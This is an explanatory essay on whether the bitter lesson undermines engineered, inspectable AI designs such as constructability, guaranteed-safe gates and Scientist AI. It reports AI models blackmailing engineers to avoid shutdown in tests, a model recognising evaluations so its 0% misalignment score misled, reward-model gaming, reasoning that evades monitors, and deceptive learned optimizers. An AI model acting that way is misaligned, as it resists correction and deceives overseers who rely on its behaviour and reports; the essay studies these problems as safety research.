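# The bitter lesson as evidence against hand-engineered alternatives to end-to-end learning

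## What the bitter lesson says and why it bears on safer designs

The bitter lesson is the claim that, in the history of artificial intelligence, general methods that exploit growing computation have in the long run beaten methods with human knowledge built in. Richard Sutton, a computer scientist at the University of Alberta and a founder of reinforcement learning (training a system by trial, error and reward), named it in a short essay in March 2019. Researchers now cite the essay on many design questions, often as if it settled them.

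Developers train today's leading AI systems rather than write them, and nobody can simply inspect the resulting networks to see what goals, if any, they have. For safety, some researchers would rather use an engineered design, meaning an AI architecture whose parts and interfaces people specify so that they can understand or check its behaviour. The usual objection is the bitter lesson, the argument that people have spent seventy years building their own ideas into AI systems, and simpler systems with more computing power keep overtaking those systems.

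### Sutton's argument

In *The Bitter Lesson*, Sutton (2019) starts from the price of computation, which has fallen exponentially for decades. He thinks most researchers work as though the computing power available to them were constant, in which case adding human knowledge would be one of the only ways to improve a program. But over a period slightly longer than a typical research project, far more computation becomes available, and methods that can use it do better. If computation doubles every 18 months, the rate Sutton uses in Sequoia Capital's 2026 podcast interview *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, it increases roughly a hundredfold in ten years.

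He draws on four fields. In chess, a program that relied on massive search beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to capture how people understand the game. About twenty years later, the same happened in Go, with programs that combined search with learning from self-play. In a 1970s speech recognition competition sponsored by DARPA, the US defence research agency, statistical methods that did much more computation beat programs containing knowledge of words, phonemes and the vocal tract. In computer vision, neural networks replaced hand-made detectors for edges and other features.

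From these cases Sutton takes four observations:

1. AI researchers have often tried to build knowledge into their systems.
2. Doing so always helps in the short term, and it satisfies the researcher.
3. In the long run it plateaus, and even inhibits further progress.
4. Breakthroughs eventually come from the opposing approach, which scales up computation through search and learning.

Search here means trying many possibilities, such as sequences of moves, and keeping the best. Learning means adjusting a system's internal settings based on data or experience. Sutton singles out these two methods because they seem to scale without limit. A faster computer can search deeper or train longer without anyone having to think of anything new.

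Sutton gives two kinds of reasons why built-in knowledge inhibits progress rather than just no longer helping. Researchers have limited time and grow attached to the approach they have invested in. Human knowledge also tends to complicate a method in ways that make it harder to scale. A disciplined research group could perhaps avoid the attachment, but its methods would still be harder to scale.

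The essay ends with a bolder thesis, that the contents of minds are "tremendously, irredeemably complex". Sutton wants researchers to stop looking for simple ways to represent space, objects, other agents or symmetries, because the outside world is endlessly complex. He thinks they should build in only "meta-methods" that can discover such representations. This thesis goes beyond the historical record to explain it, so one could accept the history and still doubt the explanation.

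Sutton writes that modern vision networks use only convolution and certain kinds of invariances. Convolution means applying the same small filter at every position in an image, so a network that has learned to detect an ear in one corner can detect it in another. This is an assumption about space that designers built in. Every learner needs some inductive bias, meaning assumptions that make it prefer some solutions over others before it sees data, because many different rules fit any finite set of examples. So Sutton can hardly be rejecting all built-in structure (features, rules, modules, interfaces, symmetries, or anything else designers fix in advance). He seems to tolerate broad assumptions that leave the details to learning, but he doesn't explain how to tell harmless assumptions from harmful ones.

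He also writes that knowledge and computation "need not run counter to each other", though in practice they tend to. He repeated the point to Sequoia Capital in 2026, saying that prior knowledge and learning should be friends. He added that researchers do need fancy algorithms, provided the algorithms scale with computation.

### Three claims under one name

People who invoke the bitter lesson often conflate three claims: that computation beats human knowledge, that learning beats hand-coding, and that a single end-to-end model beats a system of modules. End-to-end learning means training one system from raw input to final output, without anyone specifying the intermediate steps. Its opposite is a pipeline, in which designers divide the system into stages with fixed interfaces and build or train each stage separately.

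Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat Kasparov, won through massive search, so it is evidence that computation beats human knowledge, but not that learning beats hand-coding. As Sutton notes, learning did not play a big role in it. It also was not an end-to-end model, since people wrote the search procedure and much of the scheme for judging positions.

The later game programs add evidence for learning, but they still don't support removing the modules. Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, described the best algorithms of the time for Go, chess and shogi as hard-coded tree search guided by learned judgement. These are hybrid systems, which combine learned components with search, rules or checks that people specify. Vision comes closest of Sutton's four fields to supporting end-to-end learning.

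Sutton's own plans for AI also have designed parts. In *Richard Sutton* (2025), he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel about an agent with four components: a policy that selects actions, a value function that estimates how well things are going, a perception component that tracks the agent's current situation, and a transition model that predicts the consequences of actions. His newer proposal, OaK ("options and knowledge"), prescribes how these components feed one another. MIT's student newspaper, The Tech, reports in *Richard Sutton talks vision for superintelligence in Dertouzos Lecture on May 13* (2026) that he imagines a core architecture of about five pages of code, which would leave the agent to learn everything specific to the world.

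So Sutton objects to building in the contents of a mind much more than to dividing it into parts. This gives advocates of engineered designs some support, but it is limited. A learned transition model could be just as hard to read as any other large network, and Sutton chose his components to make agents capable rather than easy to inspect. He also told the MIT audience that he could not yet show large-scale examples of OaK because reliable continual learning does not exist.

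Anna Rogers, who works on language technology, makes another distinction in ICLR Blogposts' *The human knowledge loophole in the 'bitter lesson' for LLMs*. The "soft" reading of the lesson is that approaches relying on human knowledge have historically lost to approaches relying on computation, while the "hard" reading is that scale is all you need. Rogers doubts that many language researchers are seriously committed to the hard reading, and Sutton's remark about fancy algorithms suggests that he isn't either.

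### Are language models an example?

Sutton does not regard large language models, the networks behind chatbots, as a clear example of the bitter lesson, though they look like its greatest success. Developers train a general architecture on enormous amounts of text, and the resulting model outperforms systems built through decades of work on hand-written linguistic rules.

In September 2025, Patel asked Sutton whether language models are an instance of the bitter lesson. Sutton said that they use massive computation and scale with it up to the limits of the internet, but that they are also a way of putting in lots of human knowledge. He expects systems that learn from their own experience to overtake them, which would make language models another example of a method that relied on human knowledge and lost out to one that learns for itself. Patel countered that a language model might be the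 foundation on which a system then learns from experience. Sutton agreed that this was possible in principle, but said that starting from human knowledge has always turned out badly in practice. He speculated that this is because people get locked into it.

His position had changed little by 2026. He told Sequoia Capital that language models are both a positive and a negative example, because they made enormous scaling possible but the supply of human text will eventually limit them. He called synthetic data, or program-generated training material, "a big mistake", arguing that any simulated world is tiny compared with the real one. Patel and the Sequoia interviewers pressed him with successes, including mathematical olympiad problems and self-driving systems trained largely in simulation, and he has no comparable results. At MIT in May, he said "We just have to see" whether an opposing approach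 supersedes language models, The Tech reported.

Rogers points out that the original essay is about the knowledge of researchers who build systems, which leaves a large exception for the knowledge of everyone who wrote the training data. This exception is easy to miss in games such as Go, because a program can generate as many games as needed, at uniform quality, while text has to come from people. Rogers concludes that scaling has made language models more dependent on human-made material.

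The success of language models is evidence that designers need not specify how a system should parse a sentence or represent a fact, so critics of hand-specified parts can fairly cite it. But it is poor evidence that human knowledge is dispensable, because these models learn from more of it than any earlier system did.

Sutton also claims less for the lesson than many who quote him do. When Patel asked whether it would still hold once AI systems could do AI research, Sutton replied that it was an empirical observation about the past seventy years and need not apply to the next seventy.

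### Inner misalignment and the appeal of specified parts

Engineered designs are meant to address inner misalignment, in which a trained system pursues a goal other than the one its developers trained it on. The standard example comes from *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, in which Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained a network to play a simple video game called CoinRun. The character starts at the left of a level and dodges enemies and obstacles on its way to a coin. The coin gave 10 points and nothing else gave any. In every training level, the coin was at the far right. When the researchers moved it to random places, the character still dodged obstacles competently, but it ran to the right-hand end and generally ignored the coin.

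The reward was specified correctly. During training, "get the coin" and "go right" earned identical scores, so the network's inductive bias determined which one it learned. Going right was apparently easier. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah et al., 2022) replicated the result.

It is hard to predict which way the bias will go. In another test, Langosco and colleagues trained a network to reach a yellow line in a maze, then offered it a choice between a red line and a yellow gem. It went to the gem 89% of the time, following colour over shape. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 108 agents to find coloured shapes in mazes and found that shape generally mattered more than colour. They also found that preferences from a first stage of training persisted after a second stage with a different target. They built a simple model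 that predicts much of this behaviour, but only for a toy world with a handful of shapes and colours.

More varied training helps a lot. In Langosco and colleagues' experiment, placing the coin at random in just 2% of training levels greatly improved the agent's behaviour. This remedy is easy to apply and keeps learning end-to-end, but someone first has to notice that the coin is always by the right-hand wall. Nobody knows how many such coincidences there are in training data drawn from much of the internet.

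Hubinger and colleagues, who introduced the term "inner alignment", considered a narrower and more worrying case, in which a network itself searches through possible plans and scores them against an objective represented inside it. Training selects the network by its outputs, not by that objective. A sufficiently capable network of this kind might even learn to behave as though it shared the training goal when it did not, and then good behaviour in tests would prove little. The CoinRun experiment shows only that competence can carry over to a new setting without the intended goal.

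Now suppose that engineers build the CoinRun player from two parts. One finds the coin and reports its position, and the other plans a route to that position. If the coin moves, the reported position changes and so does the route. The design has no obvious place where a rule like "go right" could go unnoticed, and if the player runs past a coin, an engineer can check the reported position to see which part failed. Specified interfaces are attractive because they put the goal somewhere people can find it.

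Hubinger and colleagues discuss a version of this idea in which designers write the search procedure themselves and train a separate model only to predict the training objective. They think this bypasses some sources of misalignment, but they don't call it a solution. The learned predictor can still go wrong in unfamiliar situations. In the CoinRun case, the coin-finder might have learned to report the right-hand wall. Dividing the system makes the problem smaller and easier to test for, but I would not claim more than that for a part that had to recognise "harm" instead of a coin.

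In *Constructability* (2024), Segerie and Gédéon propose having language models write AI systems in plain, readable code, with people and automated tests checking every change. A reader of the code could then see what goal, if any, the system has. Their small prototype recognises a type of flower by combining separate detectors for parts such as petals and leaves. They could swap one petal detector for another without a noticeable loss, as a clean interface should allow. But the prototype reached only 76% accuracy, compared with 92% for an ordinary network of similar size. They also concede that code could come to embody the goal "go to the right" instead of the intended "target the coin". They expect rewriting and automated explanation to catch this error, but they haven't shown that it would.

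### The argument under examination

A gap like the one between 76% and 92% is what critics expect, and they expect it to decide the matter. Their argument, set out in steps, is this:

1. Engineered designs build in human ideas about cognition.
2. Systems that build in such ideas have lost, in the long run, to general methods that exploit computation.
3. Developers choose AI systems for their capability.
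4. So engineered designs will lose to end-to-end systems.

The conclusion is about end-to-end systems, but much of Sutton's evidence is not. Deep Blue and the Go programs beat rivals with more built-in human knowledge, but they used search procedures that people wrote. To support the conclusion, a critic needs cases in which a single trained model beat a system of modules, ideally one whose modules were also trained.

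The phrase "human ideas about cognition" is also broad. It covers both a chess expert's rules about pawn structure and a requirement that the planner take its goal from a separate, readable component. The rules try to supply the contents of a mind, which Sutton says never works for long, but the requirement is closer to the divisions in his own four-part agent. Whether it would hold back a system in the same way is an empirical question.

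Segerie and Gédéon deny that their method conflicts with the bitter lesson. They argue that the lesson requires computation and search but not deep learning, and that their method would use both at scale. This is too hasty, since Sutton gives learning as much weight as search. His own text supports a better reply. He wants the search for good approximations to be "by our methods, not by us", and in their scheme language models would do most of the searching. The remaining human contribution is the requirement that people be able to read the result, and if the world is as complex as Sutton thinks, that requirement may be the main obstacle.

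In *AI as a science, and three obstacles to alignment strategies* (2023), Nate Soares writes that the people at the forefront of the field have accepted the bitter lesson, which suggests that the fastest path to more powerful systems will probably reveal little about how they work. This worries him because he thinks the prospects for aligning smarter-than-human AI are dim without a science of artificial minds. His claim is only about the fastest path, so a slower one could still lead to equally capable systems. The claim counts against engineered designs only to the extent that developers cannot or will not wait for them.

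## The case that designs engineered for safety will be outcompeted

People who expect engineered designs to lose cite both the historical record and three reasons for it: people cannot write down what a capable mind contains, a hand-designed interface discards information that training would have used, and competing developers adopt whatever works best. If these explanations are right, they apply as much to a design built for safety as to an old speech recogniser. Roger Dearnaley states the general expectation in *A “Bitter Lesson” Approach to Aligning AGI and ASI*, a 2024 proposal for aligning AI at and beyond human level: "scale and data beat ingenious engineering to the punch, time after time".

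### Minds too complicated to write down

The usual cautionary example is Cyc, a project begun in 1984 to give a computer common sense by writing out facts and logical rules by hand. Its builders kept going long after most academic researchers had abandoned the approach. Some practitioners think Cyc, logic-based theories of language and every plan for an AI with mostly readable workings make the same mistake of assuming that intelligence has a tidy core that a clever person could write down.

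A simple spam filter shows why people make this assumption. It keeps a table with one number per word, recording how much more often the word appears in spam than in ordinary mail, and adds up the numbers for the words in each message. Anyone can read the table, because a word is already a meaningful piece of evidence. A camera produces an array of brightness values, and no single value is evidence of an apple. Methods that turn the array into "probably an apple, possibly a red ball" pass it through large tables of numbers that have no meaning individually. Researchers in speech and vision faced this problem early, while those working on language or toy planning problems could put it off for longer because their inputs already looked like symbols.

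In *AI as a science, and three obstacles to alignment strategies*, Soares similarly predicts that a detailed view of how today's language models compute their outputs would reveal "an incredible mess" of coincidences and hacks. He compares it to a codebase that seems to run smoothly until someone reads the code.

But he thinks a tangled system is inefficient and error-prone, so researchers who made it readable by untangling it would also make it more capable. If he is right, a design built on real understanding might eventually outperform the tangled one. He is pessimistic because he expects engineered designs to be late rather than weak. He guesses that the first big gains from understanding would go to capability, and that somebody would use them before anyone had learned to aim the system.

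The complexity of minds is also weak evidence against the CoinRun player with a separate coin-finder and route planner, since the coin-finder can still learn what a coin looks like through training. Critics who object to that division need an argument about the interface between the two parts.

### What an interface throws away

Suppose the first part of a system turns an input X into a message Z, and the second part sees only Z when it tries to work out the right answer Y. Write I(X; Y) for the information that the input holds about the answer, meaning how much knowing X reduces uncertainty about Y. By the data-processing inequality, a basic theorem of information theory,

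I(Z; Y) ≤ I(X; Y).

The message cannot hold more information about the answer than the input does, and it holds as much only if it keeps everything relevant to the answer.

If the coin-finder reported only the coin's position, the planner would run into enemies. The engineers would add enemies to the message, then pits, then anything else they thought of. A network trained end to end doesn't depend on engineers to list what to pass on. Training uses errors in the final output to adjust every earlier step, so the early layers learn to keep the information that later layers use. If engineers train the parts separately, the coin-finder only gets better at finding coins, even when the planner is failing because it lacks other information.

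The theorem doesn't show how large the loss is, and some loss is useful. A planner that receives a position instead of thousands of pixels has less to learn and needs fewer examples. The objection therefore gets stronger as data and computation grow, because a network can then learn what to ignore. In a design built for safety, the interface exists so that people can read what passes between the parts. Engineers could avoid most of the loss by letting the parts exchange long lists of learned numbers, but nobody could read those lists.

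The essayist Gwern Branwen makes a broader version of the argument in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*. He argues against a proposal that Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, developed from 2011. Karnofsky noted that software can calculate which action would best serve some purpose and then either carry it out or display it for a person to consider. A "tool AI" would only display it. This is an engineered design in a small way, because it places a person between planning and action.

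Branwen argues that such a tool would be less intelligent as well as less convenient. The same learning that lets a system act on the world also lets it choose which parts of an input to examine, how long to compute and which data to learn from. Making choices along the way can work better than fixing them in advance. For example, a medical trial that adapts to its early results can often stop after a fraction of the patients a fixed trial needs. Similarly, neural networks translated better once they had attention, a mechanism for drawing on whichever part of a sentence matters.

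Branwen also gives a proof, which he calls trivial, that the best agent must be at least as good as the best tool, because an agent can always decline to act, which reduces it to a tool. The same reasoning favours end-to-end systems, since a large enough network could imitate any pipeline. But this argument compares the best possible systems, while developers have to use the ones that training finds with the data and time they have. Branwen adds a similar condition, that the agent needs enough data to learn when acting is unhelpful, and calls reinforcement learning "a terrible way to learn anything complex from scratch".

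Language models, however, got much of their ability from predicting fixed text, which involves no choice of actions, so one could argue that the intelligence comes from large predictors and agents only put it to use. Even so, people were connecting OpenAI's GPT-3 to a command line within weeks of its release in June 2020, so users clearly wanted models that could act, regardless of how much agency adds to intelligence.

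### What developers adopt

Branwen's economic argument starts from Amdahl's law, which limits how much a process can gain from speeding up one part of it. If a human reviewer takes up a share h of the time for each decision, then even an infinitely fast machine makes the whole process at most 1/h times faster. A trading firm whose staff account for half the delay can at most double its speed by speeding up its machines, while a rival that removes its staff has no such limit. Reviewers can also become a source of errors. Branwen writes that by about 2007, human mistakes, even misclicks, were increasingly deciding chess games between teams that combined people and programs.

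Customers also favor agents. Drivers want to reach their destination, and directions are only a substitute for being taken there. Branwen writes, "Autonomous agent AIs are what we and the free market want". *Aren't AIs just tools?*, a page on the website for Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, similarly says that AI companies are building agents because it "makes business sense" and their users want it.

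This has held up well as a forecast about autonomy, but it applies less well to a system's internal structure. Customers can tell whether a system books the flight or only recommends one, but not whether it consists of one network or five, unless the division makes it slower, more expensive or less accurate. Competition therefore magnifies whatever disadvantage an engineered design already has, and puts little pressure on a design whose interfaces add little delay, expense or error.

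The pressure can also be resisted. Branwen allows that regulation and fear of rare disasters may slow or stop the adoption of agents, though "the pressure will always be there". In December, Mowshowitz (2026) reported in *AI #197* that Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, had set out what legislation to pace frontier AI should include, along with steps Anthropic has taken on its own. A company that asks for a law presumably doubts that voluntary steps are enough, which supports the critics' account of the race, but such a law would also change the incentives in that race.

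Evan Hubinger has tried to make "outcompeted" precise. Hubinger (2020), in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, set two tests:

- **Training competitiveness:** could a team with a reasonable lead afford to build the system this way without throwing the whole lead away?
- **Performance competitiveness:** would the finished system do the jobs that people want advanced AI to do?

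*Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) keeps the distinction but renames the first test "implementation competitiveness".

Imitative amplification, one of the proposals Hubinger scores, has a lot in common with an engineered design. A person answers questions with a model's help, developers train the model to imitate the result, and the cycle repeats. Taken to its limit, this approximates an enormous tree of people consulting one another. It would pass the performance test if people can always break a hard task into easier ones, but fail if some important problems require flashes of insight that no tree of people can reproduce. In the version Hubinger considers, a person using an earlier copy of the model also inspects each new one for deception. If the models aren't transparent enough to ever pass this inspection, the proposal fails the training test.

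Hubinger requires competitiveness partly for safety reasons, since doing nothing is perfectly safe but doesn't reduce the danger from everyone else's systems. His standard is also looser than the one critics tend to apply. A safe method may be slower than the fastest one, as long as the delay doesn't use up the developer's lead over competitors. His overview covers only proposals within current machine learning and explicitly sets aside fundamentally different approaches that start from safer foundations. It therefore doesn't assess designs that break with end-to-end learning altogether, and anyone who claims they fail his tests has to evaluate them independently.

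### Stop, or make safety scale

People who accept all this still disagree about what to do. Soares concludes that the world should "stop entirely" and look for another route to a good future, such as uploading (copying human minds onto computers). His fallback is to "make AI a science again". Under this plan, a developer could apply for a licence to build a more capable system only after showing that it understood the existing one in detail. Teams could show this by writing small programs by hand that do part of what a trained network does, or by predicting strange failures in advance. Developers would then need readable systems to proceed, so those systems would not have to win in the market.

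He doubts that it would be enough. Regulators would struggle to tell real solutions from fake ones, and a theory of how an AI thinks would have to hold the first time the AI could really seize power, a situation no laboratory test can fully reproduce. Newtonian mechanics made accurate predictions for centuries, but it would give the wrong course for a spacecraft near the speed of light. Engineered designs face the same difficulty, because a label such as "goal: coin" on an internal message is only as reliable as the theory that the message will keep that meaning in new circumstances.

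Others take the bitter lesson as advice for safety research. *The Sweet Lesson*, a 2025 post on the forum LessWrong, proposes that solutions to AI safety should improve as computation increases. In debate, for example, two AI systems argue before a judge, and a longer debate should give more confidence that the winner is honest. In deliberative alignment, a model reasons about written safety rules before it answers, so more time to reason should make it safer.

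For this to work, the ideal limit of the procedure has to be safe, because more computation only brings a system closer to that limit. According to the post, theorists should find out what the limits are. One question is whether a model trained on a written specification learns the specification itself or a set of simple heuristics, which is the same problem as in CoinRun. The post's examples include Yoshua Bengio's Scientist AI, itself an engineered design, so the requirement allows specified parts as long as they keep improving.

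Dearnaley would change the training data instead. Language models learn deceit and selfishness from human text, and later training only makes such behaviour less likely, so a suitable prompt can bring it back. He considers training a model entirely on synthetic text in which every character cares about the well-being of all humanity, but rejects this because the model would understand nothing about real people. He proposes a synthetic dataset with two kinds of text, separated by consistent markers. One shows humans behaving as they really do, and the other shows AI characters who always act well and comment on the humans' bad behaviour. When the model is in use, software keeps it inside the markers for AI text.

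Dearnaley considers the proposal faithful to the bitter lesson because it adds no modules and relies on ordinary training. It still builds in a good deal of judgment, since someone has to decide what an ideal AI would say in every situation the data covers. He expects AI to write most of that data.

### Does safety training improve with scale?

In earlier experiments with fictional scenarios, Anthropic's Claude models sometimes blackmailed engineers to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes Anthropic's attempts to correct such behaviour. Training Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples of an AI behaving well in very similar scenarios reduced its rate of misbehaviour, averaged over three tests, only from 22% to 15%. When the example answers also reasoned about ethics, the rate fell to about 3%, and nearly tripling the amount of data brought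 it to about 1%.

A quite different dataset of 3 million tokens (word fragments) worked as well as the larger set of 85 million. In it, a user faces an ethical dilemma and the AI gives advice, whereas in the tests the AI itself has to act. The resulting model also did better on a broader audit than the models trained on test-like scenarios. In another experiment, training on documents about Claude's constitution (Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave) and stories about admirable AIs cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. The benefit of training on constitutional documents persisted through later reinforcement learning.

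More data helped, but choosing better data helped far more. Claude drafted the advice and then rewrote it to fit the constitution. When the researchers left out the final rewriting, the misbehaviour rate was 19% instead of about 1%. The method therefore used computation to write and revise the advice to a standard set out in a document that people had prepared.

Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) further support Dearnaley's idea in *Model Spec Midtraining*. Before the usual alignment training, they trained models on synthetic documents discussing a specification of how the model should behave. Models with identical alignment training could end up with different values, depending on the specification in those documents. Neither experiment goes as far as Dearnaley's proposal to replace the whole training set.

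Developers can also use computation to search for better safety training. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, had AI agents devise training methods against ten failures, including deception and flattery. The best methods carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger and beat those of 28 experienced researchers, who had up to eight hours each. Giving the agents human ideas to start from did not improve their results. This is very close to Sutton's pattern, but it depends on having a benchmark for each failure to measure the agents' progress.

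It is much less certain whether good behaviour carries over to untested situations. Reece's *Alignment and distrust* (2026) quotes an essay in which Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI calls generalisation the fundamental challenge of alignment. Lindsey, of Anthropic, writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026) that alignment training often generalises poorly, and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is compatible with the earlier results, because Kutasov and colleagues found training that generalised only after the obvious kind had failed to. They also acknowledge having no systematic evidence about how their methods scale. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), Hubinger considers most current models pretty well aligned but remains very worried about future ones.

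Some safety methods may even become less effective as models improve. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than its predecessors at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning harder to monitor than an earlier model's. When a model does more of its reasoning without writing it out, people who check the model by reading its reasoning miss more.

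More optimisation can also do harm if the measure of success is flawed. Developers often train a language model against a reward model, a second network that predicts which answers people would prefer. As training continues, the predicted score keeps rising but the true quality eventually falls, because the language model has learned to produce answers that the reward model scores too highly. A commenter on *The Sweet Lesson* raises this problem and cites a finding that the gap between predicted and true quality is smaller when the reward model is larger. Past some point, then, using more computation to improve the reward model helps more than training longer against the same one.

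Tests can mislead in the same way. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was one of only two released models that Anthropic had trained on scenarios resembling the blackmail tests. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* reports that its misalignment rate on Anthropic's tests unexpectedly dropped to 0%, but the model had also become good at recognising tests. When researchers altered its internal activity to suppress some of that recognition, the rate rose to roughly 8%. This doesn't establish that the special training caused the recognition, but it shows that the 0% rate was a poor guide to the model's behaviour. Kutasov and colleagues also found that in situations far from its training, Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had not been trained on such scenarios.

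Even varied training, one of the more dependable remedies, may have a drawback. Kutasov and colleagues found that more varied safety exercises improved behaviour in unfamiliar tests. But Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), a mathematical account of which traits spread during reinforcement learning, predicts that more varied training, with the same amount of computation, favours strategies that work across many environments, including seeking reward. If some of those environments reward the wrong thing, a model could learn to do whatever is rewarded, and Kutasov and colleagues do not believe their methods would prevent this.

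## The case that engineered designs can hold their own

Researchers who propose safer architectures mostly accept that people cannot write down what a capable mind contains. They leave the contents to learning, or to language models that write code, and have people decide only a few things about structure, such as which part holds the goal and what must happen before the system may act. The bitter lesson counts against these designs only if it counts against those few decisions.

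### Readable code in place of trained networks

Constructability, proposed by Segerie and Gédéon, departs furthest from current practice. In ordinary training, each error slightly changes a huge number of internal settings. Under constructability, when the program makes an error, a language model submits a specific change to the code for review. The program may still include small neural networks for narrow jobs such as detecting petals.

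Language models already write parts of some agents. Eureka, one of the precedents that Segerie and Gédéon cite, writes reward functions, the formulas that score a robot's behaviour during training. Its formulas outperformed those of human experts. Voyager plays Minecraft by writing short programs. People can read these programs, so they could remove one written to attack humans before running the agent. But Eureka's formulas still train an ordinary neural network, and Voyager needs a large language model to write its programs. The chess program Stockfish is a purer example of engineered design. It gained more than 700 rating points before it adopted a neural network, while its code stayed about the same length.

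The reply that the bitter lesson doesn't require deep learning works only if readable programs keep improving as computation grows, which its proponents acknowledge is uncertain. They offer a rough calculation to make this plausible. Someone who learned a new concept every minute for 20 years would know about 10 million concepts. At ten lines of code each, that makes 100 million lines, about the size of Apple's macOS. The calculation assumes that a concept such as "petal" fits into ten readable lines, which critics doubt.

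Their flower recogniser is a very small test of the idea. It was 76% accurate, against 92% for the ordinary network, so it made three times as many mistakes. Guessing would score 50%, since half the pictures show the flower. A comment under the proposal gives the recogniser's accuracy as 79%, probably from an earlier version. The comparison of sizes is also unreliable, because the write-up limits each small network to 1,000 parameters in one place and 1,000 neurons in another, and a network with 1,000 neurons usually has many more than 1,000 parameters.

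How they prepared the pictures matters more than either problem. They used an existing image model to cut each picture into pieces and wanted AI models to sort the pieces into petals, discs and so on, but the models were too unreliable, so they did the sorting by hand. The prototype therefore didn't automate a step that would have to be automatic for the method to scale. It also covers only one flower and one network size. The bitter lesson is about whether such a gap grows or shrinks with more computation, and one pair of scores can't show that.

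Readable code can still be malicious. Another commenter brings up the Underhanded C Contest, in which programmers hide malicious behaviour in programs that look innocent, or at worst slightly careless. If sabotage can look like an ordinary mistake, reviewers who want to rule it out have to rule out nearly all mistakes. Strict coding rules would help, such as the requirement at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory that almost every loop in its C programs have a limit that a checking tool can confirm. Segerie and Gédéon would confine the code-writing model to the laboratory and release only the audited program, but they assume for now that deep deception by that model is not a problem.

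They also don't expect to build anything more powerful than deep learning can. They imagine many narrow programs working together, such as one that lets a household robot wash dishes and another that lets it walk the dog. For that purpose, a readable program only has to do one job well enough, even if the best general system does it better.

### Checking outputs from outside

Another approach leaves the capable system alone and puts a gate in front of it. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, divide the gate into three parts:

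- **World model:** predicts what would happen if the AI produced a given output.
- **Safety specification:** states mathematically which effects are acceptable.
- **Verifier:** proves that the output meets the specification according to the world model, or calculates a limit on the probability that it doesn't.

One of their examples is a machine that makes DNA to order. An AI proposes a sequence, the world model relates molecular structures to disease, and the specification sets a maximum risk. The machine makes the sequence only if the verifier can show that the risk stays below the maximum.

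The framework doesn't restrict how developers make the AI behind the gate, which could be an unreadable network trained end to end. This is a good answer to the objection that hand-designed interfaces discard information, because the network can use all the information it has while it works on a proposal, and only the finished proposal has to pass through the interface. The developer does lose time to checking, as well as good proposals that the verifier cannot prove safe.

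The world model has to predict only the quantities in the specification, over the range of outputs the AI can produce, so it doesn't have to predict as well as the AI it checks. Engineers can prove that a bridge will survive an earthquake of a given strength without modelling the climate, and a DNA checker similarly doesn't need a model of the stock market. Language models could write the world model as a probabilistic program (readable code that calculates with uncertain quantities), or developers could train it from data, so people wouldn't have to build it by hand.

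But these options differ in safety. Dalrymple and colleagues rank world models from 0 to 5 by how much safety each would provide. A trained simulator that nobody can interpret is at level 1, and causal models fully audited by human experts are at level 3. The simulator benefits most easily from more computation, while the audited model needs scarce experts. The bitter lesson could therefore apply inside the gate too, with developers tempted to give up the audit and use the simulator because it predicts better.

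They concede that for human behaviour there may be a fundamental trade-off between readability and accuracy. They would deal with this by having the world model include a set of things people might do, without estimating how likely each is, and requiring the proof to hold for all of them. This keeps the model readable, but as the set grows, fewer useful actions will meet that requirement.

Guarantees also weaken over time. Suppose the world model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, and the verifier has proved a plan safe for n steps according to that model. The plan is then safe in the real world with probability at least

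(1 − ε)ⁿ.

If errors are independent and occur at a rate of one in a thousand steps, a system has a 99% chance of completing ten steps without an error, but only a 37% chance of completing a thousand. Guaranteeing 99% over a thousand steps would require an error rate of about one in 100,000. Long autonomous tasks, which customers increasingly want, are therefore the hardest to guarantee. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest approving a system for a limited period, monitoring it for signs that the world model is wrong, and switching to a simple backup controller if any appear.

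Sutton's view that the world is endlessly complex suggests a broader objection, that predicting harm alone may require predicting almost everything. Whether a chatbot's advice will harm someone, for example, depends on that person's health, finances, family and much else. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that an AI can be dangerous only if it can carry out complicated plans reliably, in which case accurate enough world models must be possible. This is a fair argument that such models can exist, but it doesn't show that people could read them.

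They have a better argument for readability, which is that a model of the world can be much simpler than good behaviour in it. The rules of chess fit on a page, for example, but no one can write out how to play well. So people may find it easier to build a readable world model than a readable decision-maker. Chess is a somewhat favourable example, since people invented its rules and nobody has a rule book for a hospital. The framework should therefore be most competitive in tasks with narrow specifications, such as building a DNA synthesiser that cannot make certain pathogens or a computer that nobody can log in to without the right credentials.

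Choosing a safer design can mean giving up capability, money or time, but Dalrymple and colleagues expect most of this to be a one-time loss. Developers would be able to reuse good specifications and proof tools with each new AI, whereas they have to repeat thorough testing. In 2024, formal proofs about even simple software took specialists a great deal of work, and Dalrymple and colleagues expected AI to take over much of it. That prediction has held up well, since AI systems now produce machine-checked proofs of research-level mathematics. The world model and the specification remain harder to build than the proof tools. The UK's Safeguarded AI programme, which Dalrymple has led, set out to build all three.

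### A predictor without goals

A gate needs something to estimate risk, and Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning and a co-author of the framework, wants to build it as a "Scientist AI". In 2025 he founded the nonprofit LawZero to develop the idea. One part of the design proposes theories that could explain the data, and the other combines the theories' predictions to answer questions. The system is meant to advise on an agent's plan, or block the plan if the probability of harm is too high, without having goals of its own.

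The combination follows a standard rule of probability. If D is the data and T stands for a theory, then

P(answer | question, D) = Σ P(T | D) × P(answer | question, T),

where the sum runs over all the theories. Each theory's prediction counts in proportion to how probable the theory is, given the data.

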